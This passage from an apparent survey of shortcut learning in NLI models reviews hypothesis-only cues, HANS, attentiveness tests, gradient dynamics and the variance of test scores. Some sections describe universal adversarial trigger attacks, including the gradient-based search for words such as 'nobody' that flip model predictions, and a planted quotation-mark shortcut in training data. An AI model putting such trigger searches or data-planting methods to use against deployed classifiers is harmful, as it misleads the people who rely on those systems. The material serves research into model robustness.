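Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into a hard subset, which their fastText classifier got wrong, and an easy subset, which it got right. They then compared how three neural networks performed on the two subsets. The networks were the Decomposable Attention Model (DAM), the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) and the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), all of which take both sentences as input and were strong NLI models before BERT.

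| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, easy | MultiNLI matched, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

A model that reproduced the hypothesis-only classifier's answers would score 100% on the easy subset and 0% on the hard one. DIIN got 72.7% of the hard SNLI examples right, so it must have used the premises. Its accuracy was still about 21 points lower than on the easy examples. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

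The gap probably exaggerates that reliance, because the examples a classifier fails on include a disproportionate share of wrong labels. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 SNLI test labels are wrong. Since the cues mostly suggest the true label, the classifier would be marked wrong on about 42 of these 50, putting them among the 330 hard examples and the other 8 among the 670 easy ones. A perfect model that used no cues would then score 99% on the easy subset and 87% on the hard one. The 5% error rate is hypothetical but plausible, since Proebsting and Poliak disagreed with 7.3% of the SNLI labels they checked. The test labels may be cleaner, because five people voted on them. Ambiguous examples would have a similar effect.

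Some labels look wrong. In one of the 526 MultiNLI examples that all 100 BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues got wrong, the premise is that 58% of a company's hospital beds lie empty. The hypothesis repeats this and adds "said the report". The example is labeled entailment, although the premise mentions no report.

The hard subset also reverses cues instead of removing them. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing all the contradictions containing "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it suggests the wrong label. A model that gives "no" a little weight as a sign of contradiction therefore does worse on the hard subset than it would on a test where "no" was uninformative.

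A more recent experiment gives mixed evidence on how much of the accuracy gap between easy and hard examples comes from cues. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) turned SNLI premises into pictures with an image generator and asked GPT-4o to label hypotheses from the pictures. They compared it with a RoBERTa model fine-tuned for NLI that read the original sentences, using 276 easy and 285 hard hypotheses. Both models were considerably less accurate on the hard ones. GPT-4o was not fine-tuned for the task, so its gap may partly reflect examples that are difficult for any method, although it could have learned SNLI's patterns from its general training data. But a cruder method that only ranked hypotheses by their similarity to the picture had a much smaller gap, and if the hard examples were simply mislabelled, its accuracy on them should have dropped too.

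Ignatev and colleagues also scored each hypothesis with BLEU, a measure of the words and phrases two texts share. Labels predicted from this score were correct more often on the hard subset than on the easy one. Filtering out examples with useful hypothesis cues may therefore make another cue, overlap between the sentences, more predictive in the examples that remain.

### Inserted words

Easy and hard subsets contain different examples, so they can differ in many ways besides their cues. Adding a word to an existing hypothesis avoids this problem. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for single words that would push a model towards a chosen wrong label when added to the start of any SNLI hypothesis.

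The search starts by placing "the" in front of a batch of hypotheses. The model represents each word as a vector $e$, and its loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when it gives the chosen wrong label a high probability. The gradient $\nabla_e \mathcal{L}$, averaged over the batch, describes how the loss changes when the vector moves slightly. It can therefore estimate the effect of replacing the current word with any other word in the vocabulary, and the search picks the word $e'$ with the lowest estimate:

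$$\underset{e'}{\arg\min}\;(e' - e)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e}\mathcal{L}$$

It then recalculates the gradient with the new word in place and repeats the process.

For entailed hypotheses, the search found the word "nobody", which cut ESIM's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.03% and DAM's from 89.5% to 0.15%. DAM classified 99.43% of these hypotheses as contradictions. Neutral examples were nearly as vulnerable, with "sleeps" reducing ESIM's accuracy from 84.6% to 4.6%. Accuracy on contradictions fell much less, by an average of 8 to 19 points depending on the model.

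To connect this to the dataset, Wallace and colleagues also tested words taken directly from the list of those most associated with contradiction, without using the search. DAM's accuracy on entailed hypotheses fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked".

These figures should be read with caution because the added word can change the correct answer. Adding "no" to "people are outdoors" produces a sentence that contradicts most outdoor photographs. "Naked people are outdoors" no longer follows from a caption about people in a park, so a model could reasonably stop answering "entailment". "Tv people are outdoors" is the best of the three tests because it is not a meaningful sentence and gives no reason to change the answer. Even so, the model's answer might change because the input is strange, not because "tv" is a cue for contradiction.

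Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, ran the control needed to test this objection. They found trigger words using ESIM, then tested them on ELECTRA-small, along with words drawn at random from the SNLI vocabulary.

| Correct label before the change | No added word | Random word | Trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.2% | 71.2% | 25.8% |
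| Neutral | 86.7% | 84.0% | 25.8% |
| Contradiction | 91.1% | 91.6% | 83.6% |

Adding a random word to the front of an entailed hypothesis lowers accuracy by 19 points, and using a trigger word instead lowers it by another 45. The neutral examples are the clearest case, because random words barely affect them. ELECTRA-small labeled 73.6% of neutral examples "contradiction" with triggers such as "cat" and "cats", compared with 10.1% with random words, even though putting "cats" in front of a sentence does not make it false. Since the triggers came from a different network, the effect probably comes from the shared training data and not from a quirk of one model.

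Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, repeated the attack with code based on the original. Accuracy on entailed SNLI hypotheses fell from 91.0% to 0.06% with "nobody", 0.18% with "no" and 0.12% with "mars". They list "sisters", which cut accuracy to 0.6%, as a random trigger. It is not a control like Verma and Agarwal's, because Arockiaraj and colleagues drew words at random and then kept the ones that lowered accuracy most. "Sisters" may also be a cue, since calling two girls in a photograph sisters is an easy way to write a neutral hypothesis.

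The study's most telling results are from attacks that raised accuracy instead of lowering it. Adding "because" to the start of neutral hypotheses raised accuracy from 88.1% to 95.7%, and adding "spaghetti" to the start of contradictions raised it from 79.5% to 89.7%. Neither word has any bearing on how the two sentences relate, so the model probably treats each as evidence for a label.

Contradictions resist these attacks in all three studies. Wallace and colleagues suspect that a model needs high overlap between the premise and hypothesis to answer "entailment", and one fixed word cannot create overlap with thousands of different premises. Verma and Agarwal suggest that contradictory hypotheses already contain words that signal contradiction, such as "sleeping", and that these outweigh the added word. Both explanations could be true, and both involve cues.

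### Weaker cues

Besides extreme cases like "nobody" and "cat", the words with the highest $z$ in SNLI include ordinary ones like "for" and "there", which are too weakly linked to a label to flip many answers. To test whether models respond to these ordinary words as well, Gardner and colleagues gave the model a single word as the premise with an empty hypothesis, then as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the two probabilities it assigned to a label.

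For each label, Gardner and colleagues compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ to the 50 with the lowest, leaving out words that appeared fewer than 20 times. ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, was fine-tuned on SNLI and assigned entailment a probability 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-$z$ words than for the low-$z$ words. The difference was 7.9 points for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. For RoBERTa fine-tuned on RTE, a much smaller dataset from the older NLI competitions, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. They attribute this to RTE's size, about a hundredth of SNLI's, which fits their argument that more data from a biased procedure gives a model more evidence for each cue. But the two experiments used different models, so dataset size may not fully explain the result.

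These results show that ALBERT learned which labels the words usually go with, but not how much the words affect its predictions when it is also given a premise. A model given only the word "there" must still output a label, and it is reasonable to favour the one that usually goes with that word. Gardner and colleagues chose these unnatural inputs because swapping words in real sentences would mostly produce nonsense, and they acknowledge that the same words may affect a model's predictions differently in context.

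### Overlap between the two sentences

Some cues depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. When crowd workers write a true sentence by deleting words from the premise, every word in the resulting hypothesis also appears in the premise. A model can then learn to predict "entailment" whenever the overlap is high. A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect this cue because it isn't given the premise, so a dataset on which that classifier fails may still contain the cue.

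HANS, the set of 30,000 template-based examples by McCoy and colleagues, tests three versions of the overlap rule. For each rule, the table gives an example where it wrongly predicts "entailment". The last two columns show how many MultiNLI training examples the rule covers.

| Rule | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is... | Example where this is wrong | Rule right in MultiNLI | Rule wrong in MultiNLI |
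|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | "The doctors visited the lawyer." / "The lawyer visited the doctors." | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The senator near the lawyer danced." / "The lawyer danced." | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." / "The actor slept." | 1,004 | 58 |

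Each rule is a special case of the one above it, so the counts are nested. The lexical overlap rule is right for 89% of the MultiNLI examples it covers, and the other two are right for about 95% of theirs. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the original rule.

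The templates rule out several other ways of getting the answers. Every noun can plausibly be the subject or object of the verbs used with it, so "The lawyer visited the doctors" is as believable as the reverse, and the hypothesis alone gives little indication of the answer. Where an example depends on a verb that can take different kinds of object, such as "believed", McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in each relevant construction in the MultiNLI training data.

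The four tested models almost always answered "entailment", though BERT did so less consistently than DAM, ESIM and SPINN (a network that processes sentences as grammatical trees). BERT was right on 39% of examples like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor", but on none of the examples that swap subject and object. Given a sentence like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly rejected the inference that the doctor resigned in 49% of cases, but never the inference that the lawyer danced.

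The difficulty of HANS does not seem to explain the pattern of the models' errors, nearly all of which were on non-entailed examples. Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, compared with 92% for a similar group on MultiNLI in an earlier study, but they did about equally well on entailed examples (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%). Three linguists who didn't know the dataset averaged 97%.

Models might also fail on HANS because they can't represent who did what to whom, in which case the failure is little evidence that they rely on shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues tested this by adding 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to the MultiNLI training data, an increase of about 8%. The retrained models did very well on HANS, except that DAM, which has no access to word order, still failed where order matters. BERT's MultiNLI accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT can therefore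 tell HANS's entailed and non-entailed examples apart, but ordinary MultiNLI training doesn't lead it to do so.

The retraining did not give BERT a general understanding of sentence structure. When the extra examples included passive premises that don't entail the hypothesis but none that do, BERT got 0% of the entailed passive cases right. It may have learned a new shortcut, answering "non-entailment" for every passive premise.

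BERT's failure on HANS is easy to reproduce. In *UNMASK* (2026), a study of methods for finding shortcuts, BERT with ordinary fine-tuning scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 52.4% on HANS. On the HANS examples where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, it averaged 9.5%, though scores varied widely between training runs.

HANS shows how a model behaves when every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise and no other cue indicates the answer, but not how often overlap determines a model's answer on ordinary examples. Only 2,419 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs (0.6%) have complete overlap of this kind. Partial overlap is much more common and may have a similar but weaker effect, which the HANS templates do not measure.

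### Whether models ignore the premise

Work on hypothesis cues led some researchers to suspect that models trained on SNLI hardly use the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) challenged this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They compared the models to a person who learns a task from examples that allow cheating. The person has to cheat to get the answers when the premises are missing, but may still learn to do the task properly when they are included.

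To find out which happens, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. They started from SNLI test examples that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these are the most likely to contain cues. In one example, the original premise has a girl walking an ox through a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the new premise, she sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis. One author wrote the edits and the other labelled them without seeing the intended answer. Their agreement was substantial (0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give).

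A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer before and after the edit, so it could not be right both times. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI with both sentences, gave the new correct answer for 76% to 90% of the edited examples in five of the six possible label changes. In the sixth, from neutral to entailment, it was right only 42% of the time. With 50 examples of each change, chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Neutral hypotheses typically mention purposes and extra details, and RoBERTa may have kept treating these as signs of "neutral" even when the new premise confirmed them.

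Srikanth and Rudinger made another 300 examples from a related dataset, in which the model decides whether new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The results were similar, at 75% and 76% for the two directions. They conclude that a high hypothesis-only score indicates that models might be ignoring the premise but does not prove that they are.

This is convincing evidence that models don't ignore the premise, but the cues may still influence them. RoBERTa averaged 73% on the edited SNLI examples across the six label changes, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. Unclear edits may account for some of this drop. The rest is consistent with a model that reads both sentences but gives the cue too much weight.

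Writing the edits by hand limits such a test to a few hundred examples. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated it in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They take an example the model labels "entailment" or "contradiction" and replace its premise with one from another example chosen at random. If the hypothesis is "The other men were shuffled around" and the new premise is "The dog barked", the correct label becomes neutral. They define attentiveness as the share of answers that change, averaged over five random premises per example.

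Attentiveness, the share of answers a model changed when the premise was unrelated to the hypothesis, varied by dataset. It was 97% to 100% for the models that had learned RTE. For MultiNLI, it ranged from 46.9% to 81.8% across twelve fine-tuned models.

Elazar and colleagues also compared attentiveness with models' scores on only part of the input. Models were mostly attentive on datasets such as RTE, where the partial-input score was close to the score from always guessing the most common label. But a high partial-input score did not reliably predict inattention. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, a model trained on part of the input scored 98.5%, yet models trained on the full input had attentiveness scores of about 98% or more. These results support Srikanth and Rudinger's warning about hypothesis-only scores, but also show that MultiNLI models depend too little on the premise.

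The swap test is weaker for contradictions. As the example of the two sunken boats showed, a contradiction in NLI depends on the assumption that both sentences describe the same scene. A model that assumes this of unrelated sentences may well compare them and answer "contradiction". Elazar and colleagues inspected 50 swapped pairs from each dataset and found that the original answer was wrong for every pair from MultiNLI. In SNLI, where so many captions are about a man or a woman doing something, neutral was correct for only 70% of the swapped pairs, and they dropped the dataset. But a model sees few unrelated pairs in MultiNLI training and may not have learned to label them neutral. A repeated answer of "entailment" is therefore much better evidence that the model ignored the premise than a repeated answer of "contradiction". The attentiveness score combines the two.

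A high score also has a limit, as Elazar and colleagues point out. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so a model that relies on word overlap will stop answering "entailment" and score well. The same model would fail on HANS. So although a model must use the premise to do the task properly, using it doesn't rule out a shortcut.

### Models that answer from a prompt

Larger language models can label NLI examples without fine-tuning, using a prompt that contains instructions and sometimes a few worked examples. This gives them less exposure to a dataset's cues, though their general training data may have included the dataset.

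Elazar and colleagues tried this with GPT-3 (text-davinci-003). With instructions alone, its attentiveness on MultiNLI was 92.9%, higher than that of any fine-tuned model. With three worked examples, one for each label, it fell to 66.0%, and with nine it was 62.0%. GPT-3's accuracy on the normal test rose over the same range, so anyone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that the examples helped. By contrast, the largest Flan-T5 model they tested had an attentiveness of about 99% with or without worked examples.

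Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised MultiNLI's labels, which would make it accurate on the original pairs and unreliable on the swapped ones. Memorisation can't be the full explanation, because the model and the questions were the same with and without worked examples. The worked examples may instead have taught GPT-3 that the two sentences always belong together. When the researchers added mismatched pairs labelled "neutral" to the prompt, attentiveness rose from 66.2% to 76.7%, but accuracy fell from 77.4% to 66.4%.

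Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested newer models by deleting all the nouns from the examples, then measured how much of each model's accuracy above chance remained. A score of 100% would mean that deleting the nouns did not affect accuracy, and 0% would mean that the model did no better than chance.

| Model | MultiNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72% | 19% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 48% | 26% |
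| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 37% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 17% | 23% |

Deleting nouns can also make a model favour one answer, and the resulting loss of accuracy is weak evidence of what the model can still infer. GPT-4o gave its most common answer to 38% of the MultiNLI examples when they were intact and 65% when the nouns were deleted. Correcting for this shift reduced its loss of accuracy from 28.2 to 20.9 points, and the table uses the corrected figure.

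A model that keeps a high percentage of its above-chance accuracy is not necessarily using a shortcut. If one sentence says that somebody is running and the other says that the same person is sitting, a careful reader can find the contradiction without knowing who it is. Differences between datasets are more informative, because the model and the deletion stay the same. GPT-4o keeps 56% of its above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI but only 26% on ANLI, whose hypotheses crowd workers wrote to fool a model. This suggests that MultiNLI examples contain more clues outside their nouns, some of them legitimate and some not. On MultiNLI, fine-tuned RoBERTa also keeps a larger share than any of the three prompted models, as one would expect if fine-tuning teaches a model the dataset's own cues.

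The SEA-NLI experiment by Chomphooyod and colleagues gives clearer evidence of a prompted model using the premise. On the main part of the dataset, Gemma had an F1 score of 87.2 with both sentences and 23.6 without the premise, so its good answers must have depended on the premise. The drop doesn't show how Gemma used the premise, because a rule based on word overlap would fail just as badly without it.

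## Why examples that share a cue are answered together

A model uses the same parameters for every example. If some of those parameters link a cue to a label, changing them can change the model's answers to every example with that cue.

### One weight for one cue

The simplest case is a linear classifier that only decides whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise. It gives each feature $k$, such as the presence of the word "nobody", a weight $w_k$. To score an example, it adds up the weights of the features the example has:

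$$s(x) = \sum_k w_k x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is 1 if the example has the feature and 0 if not. A standard formula turns the score into a probability, and the classifier predicts "contradiction" when the score is above zero. Raising the weight of "nobody" by 0.5 raises the score of every hypothesis that contains the word by 0.5 and leaves all other scores unchanged.

Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which reduces the error on one or more examples. With the usual loss function, a step on a training example $u$ changes the score of another example $o$ by

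$$\Delta s(x_o) = \eta\,(y_u - p_u)\sum_k x_{u,k}\,x_{o,k}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $y_u$ is 1 if $u$ is a contradiction and 0 if not, and $p_u$ is the probability of contradiction that the classifier currently gives it. The sum counts the features that the two examples share. Suppose all weights start at zero, so that $p_u$ is 0.5, and the step size is 0.2. A step on the contradiction "Nobody is eating" adds 0.1 to the weights of its three words. The score of "Nobody has a hat" also rises by 0.1, although the classifier has not trained on that sentence.

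The word "is" gains just as much weight from this step, but it appears with all three labels, so later examples lower its weight again. Nearly every example with "nobody" raises that word's weight.

A higher score changes the answer only if it crosses zero, which depends on the example's other features. Suppose that runs differ only in the weight of "nobody", and take two contradictions that contain the word. Each has a threshold that the weight must exceed for the classifier to be right. Runs get the harder example right with probability $p_i$ and the easier one with probability $p_j$. Any run that gets the harder one right also gets the easier one right, so the probability of getting both right is $p_i$, and

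$$\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j) = p_i - p_i p_j = p_i(1 - p_j)$$

With probabilities of a correct answer of 0.3 and 0.8, the covariance is 0.06. It is positive unless all runs get one of the examples right or all get one of them wrong.

Jordan found very little variation between runs of a linear model with a penalty on large weights. The loss of such a model has a single lowest point, so every run ends up with nearly the same weights. The linear case explains why predictions for examples that share a cue change together, but explaining why runs differ requires neural networks.

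### Overlapping gradients in neural networks

A neural network has no single weight for "nobody". Many parameters help to process the word, and they process other words too. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, measure how strongly two examples are linked by comparing their gradients. An example's gradient $g$ lists how fast its loss would rise as each parameter increases, so training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. A small step of size $\varepsilon$ on example 1 changes the loss on example 2 by about

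$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_2 \approx -\varepsilon\, g_1 \cdot g_2$$

The step reduces the loss on both examples if the product is positive, but reduces one loss and raises the other if it is negative. In the linear classifier, this product contains the same count of shared features as before.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) splits the effect of a training step on the model's prediction for another example into three factors. The first is the gap between the model's prediction for the training example and the correct label. The second adjusts for the model's current prediction on the other example. The third, $\mathcal{K}$, multiplies the gradients of the model's outputs on the two examples and measures how similar the examples are to the model. When Ren trained a network on handwritten digits, a step on a "4" also made it more likely to label a "9" as "4", but had almost no effect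 on a "0". Two hypotheses that share only the word "nobody" could likewise be similar to an NLI model if its answers depend heavily on that word. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) bases its analysis of large language models on the same one-step effect, added up over the words or word pieces of an answer.

Fort and colleagues also measured the overlap in BERT as they fine-tuned it on MultiNLI. Early in training, examples with the same label had similar gradients, and examples with different labels had opposing ones. Both effects faded towards zero as training continued. This shows that MultiNLI examples affect one another through shared parameters, but not how much of the effect comes from artifacts, because Fort and colleagues grouped the examples by label, not by cue. A model that was only adjusting how often it gave each answer would probably show a similar pattern.

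Gradient overlap describes a training step within one run, whereas inter-example covariance compares finished runs. A rough calculation connects them. If two runs end with parameters that differ by a small amount $\delta$, their outputs on an example $x$ differ by about $\nabla f(x) \cdot \delta$, where $\nabla f(x)$ is the gradient of the output. Suppose that $\delta$ varies randomly between runs, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every parameter and no correlation between parameters. Then

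$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(x_i), f(x_j)\big) \approx \sigma^2\, \nabla f(x_i) \cdot \nabla f(x_j)$$

The product on the right is the same measure of similarity as Ren's $\mathcal{K}$. Examples that affect each other during training should therefore also vary together between runs. The parameters of real runs may differ by more than a small amount, and some may differ more than others, so the formula gives a reason to expect covariance but not a reliable estimate of its size.

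### Why models learn cues early

Gradients also help explain why models learn common cues quickly. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, considers two examples, $a$ and $b$, that the network can improve on in two ways each. One way helps only that example, and the other helps both. When training adds up the gradients, the shared part counts twice:

$$g = g_{a_1} + 2g_{ab} + g_{b_1}$$

The advantage grows with the number of examples. The loss initially falls at a rate proportional to the squared length of the total gradient. For $m$ examples with gradients of equal length, the rate is proportional to $m$ if the gradients are unrelated and to $m^2$ if they are identical. The loss on a thousand examples that all benefit from the same change therefore falls about a thousand times as fast as the loss on a thousand unrelated ones. In Chatterjee's experiments on handwritten digits with some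 labels shuffled, the network learned the correctly labelled images faster than the mislabelled ones, which have less in common.

Chatterjee uses this argument to explain why networks work well on new data. It applies equally to useful patterns and artifacts because it depends only on how many examples a change helps.

A cue learned early can also slow the learning of anything else. How much a training example changes the model depends on the gap between the model's prediction and the correct label. If the model gives the correct label a probability of one third, the gap is 0.67. Once a cue has raised the probability to 0.95, the gap is only 0.05, and the example does little to teach the model how the two sentences relate. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls this gradient starvation. In one experiment, a network trained on brightened photographs of dogs and darkened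 photographs of cats relied only on brightness. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives an example with points in a plane, where a network separated two classes using only one of the two axes. Training for longer or changing the optimisation method did not help.

Common patterns do not keep their advantage throughout training. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) points out that once a model classifies most examples correctly, a few difficult ones strongly influence the gradient. In MultiNLI, these could include the 261 training examples that contradict the lexical overlap rule. If so few examples determine how far a model corrects the rule, their order could affect the result, which is one plausible reason that runs diverge.

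The evidence from NLI is suggestive. In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021), Du, Manjunatha and colleagues split the MultiNLI training data into two halves, one with strong shortcuts and one with weak ones. They trained BERT on one half and then the other, checking its validation accuracy ten times during the first pass through the data. Accuracy rose quickly during training on the strong-shortcut half, but fell during training on the weak-shortcut half when that half came second.

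The result is partly circular because Du and colleagues defined shortcut examples partly by early learning. Their score depended partly on whether the model treated an example much the same way after the first pass as it did at the end of training. They also froze BERT's own parameters during the first pass and trained only the new layers on top, so the experiment shows what those layers can quickly extract from BERT's existing representations of the sentences.

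*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) avoids the circularity by building the shortcuts into its reading comprehension datasets. Each question has one version that simple word matching can solve and one that requires recognising a paraphrase. Models usually learned the word-matching versions early. When these made up more of the training data, the models quickly learned to match words and learned less about recognising paraphrases.

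Whether a model uses a cue depends partly on how easy the cue is to extract, as well as how common it is. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), earlier work by Lovering and colleagues found that two things predict a feature's influence: how easily it can be extracted from the pretrained model, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gives for it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports a similar result for images. When two features were equally predictive, networks typically relied more on the one that was easier to read off with a linear classifier before training, and they sometimes relied on such a feature over a more predictive one. A single word like "nobody" is presumably easier to extract than a conflict between two sentences.

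How much a model relies on a shortcut also depends on how it is trained. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour was a shortcut to the label. The networks learned the colour first and the digit later. Smaller training batches, which make each step more random, reduced the networks' reliance on colour, whereas adding noise to the images increased it.

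### The variance of a test score

The effect of covariance on a test score follows from the definition of accuracy. On a test with $N$ examples, a run's accuracy is the average of its correctness indicators:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i$$

The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances of all ordered pairs of its terms, including each term paired with itself. An indicator's covariance with itself is its variance, and every other pair appears twice, once in each order. Dividing by $N^2$ gives the decomposition that Zhou and colleagues use:

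$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

The sum over single examples is the independent variance, and the sum over pairs is the inter-example covariance. For a test of examples A and C from the earlier table of four runs, the independent variance is 0.125 and the covariance is zero. For a test of A and B, the covariance is also 0.125, which doubles the total variance to 0.25.

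Some independent variance is unavoidable for an imperfect model whose runs are calibrated as a group. Calibration here means that when, for example, 70% of runs choose a certain label for each of a group of examples, that label is right for about 70% of those examples. Runs that never disagreed could therefore be calibrated only if they were always right. Jordan proves that a training procedure with calibrated but imperfect runs must produce some variance on a finite test set.

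If all examples have the same probability $p$ of a correct answer and all pairs have the same correlation $\rho$, the decomposition becomes much simpler. Each of the $N$ variances is $p(1-p)$, and each of the $N(N-1)/2$ covariances is $\rho\,p(1-p)$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\big[1 + (N-1)\rho\big]$$

The fraction in front is the variance for independent examples. The bracket, which survey statisticians call the design effect, is the factor by which correlation multiplies that variance.

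Even a weak correlation matters when $N$ is large. For 1,000 examples from one HANS template with $p = 0.5$, the standard deviation of accuracy would be 1.6 percentage points if the answers were independent. With a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is about 51 and the standard deviation is 11.3 points, the same as for about 20 independent examples. Adding more examples from the template would barely reduce the standard deviation, which cannot fall below $\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}$, or 11.2 points.

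If examples are correlated only within groups of size $m$, the $N$ in the bracket becomes $m$. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to safety tests whose prompts come from templates. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for groups of ten prompts and 3.4 for groups of 25.

### A test with 1,000 examples

Real test sets contain some examples that share a cue and others that don't. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 examples, 200 share a cue that points to the wrong label. A run that follows the cue gets all 200 wrong, and a run that ignores it gets all 200 right. Every run has a 90% chance of getting each of the other 800 right, independently of the rest.

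The 800 ordinary examples have a combined variance of 800 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 72. Dividing by 1,000² and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.85 percentage points. The 200 cue examples account for 20 points of accuracy. If half the runs follow the rule, these examples contribute 20 points in half the runs and zero in the others, a standard deviation of 10 points.

The table compares this with other possibilities. The variances are in squared percentage points.

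| Answers to the 200 cue examples | Mean accuracy | Independent variance | Inter-example covariance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the runs follow the rule, half do not | 82% | 1.22 | 99.50 | 10.0 points |
| One run in ten follows the rule | 90% | 0.90 | 35.82 | 6.1 points |
| Each answer is an independent coin flip | 82% | 1.22 | 0 | 1.1 points |
| Every run follows the rule | 72% | 0.72 | 0 | 0.85 points |
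| No run follows the rule | 92% | 0.72 | 0 | 0.85 points |

Each example is as hard and as unstable in the top row as in the coin-flip row, so the two rows have the same mean accuracy and the same independent variance. Yet the standard deviation is nine times larger in the top row. Pairs of cue examples make up only 4% of all pairs in the test, but they produce 99% of the variance in that row. A researcher who trained the model once would probably report an accuracy close to 72% or 92%, and almost never the average of 82%.

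When every training run follows the same shortcut, the score is as stable across runs as when none does. Repeating the training therefore doesn't reveal that the model gets 200 examples wrong because of the shortcut.

### Reliance has to differ between runs

Real runs may follow a rule only some of the time. Let $R$ be the probability that a run follows the rule on any one of the cue examples, and suppose that its answers to them are independent once $R$ is fixed. Where the rule is wrong, the run is right with probability $1 - R$. For two such examples,

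$$\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j) = E\big[(1-R)^2\big] - \big(E[1-R]\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(R)$$

where $E$ is the average over runs. The covariance equals the variance of reliance between runs, whatever the average reliance is. If $R$ is 0.5 in every run, the answers are the independent coin flips in the table. If it is 1 in every run, all the answers are wrong. The covariance is zero both times. If half the runs have an $R$ of 0.4 and the other half 0.6, the covariance is only 0.01, but the standard deviation of the whole test still rises from 1.1 to 2.3 points.

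Du and colleagues produced an extreme case of shared reliance by planting a shortcut. They added an unusual quotation mark to the start of the hypothesis in 10% of MultiNLI's entailed training examples and trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They then put the mark in front of every hypothesis in the hard subset. Averaged over three runs, the model got 100% of the entailed examples right and 0% of the neutral and contradictory ones. Every run therefore labeled every example as entailed, and because the answers didn't vary between runs, the covariance between examples was zero. The runs also broke the calibration condition in Jordan's proof, because they all gave the same wrong answer on the neutral and contradictory examples.

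Models may often rely on the same strong cues. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared how much image classifiers depended on misleading features in each class of image. When one model depended heavily on them in a class, other models tended to as well, with an average $r^2$ of 0.69 between pairs of models. This result measures agreement between models, not covariance between runs.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found that models pretrained with different random seeds can differ greatly in ways that ordinary evaluation does not reveal. They pretrained 278 small language models on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned the models to calculate angles between cities within one of two regions and tested them on combinations of cities from both. The final pretraining losses were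 all within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed combinations ranged from 7% to 50%. Models that failed on the mixed combinations did as well on the familiar type of question as models that succeeded.

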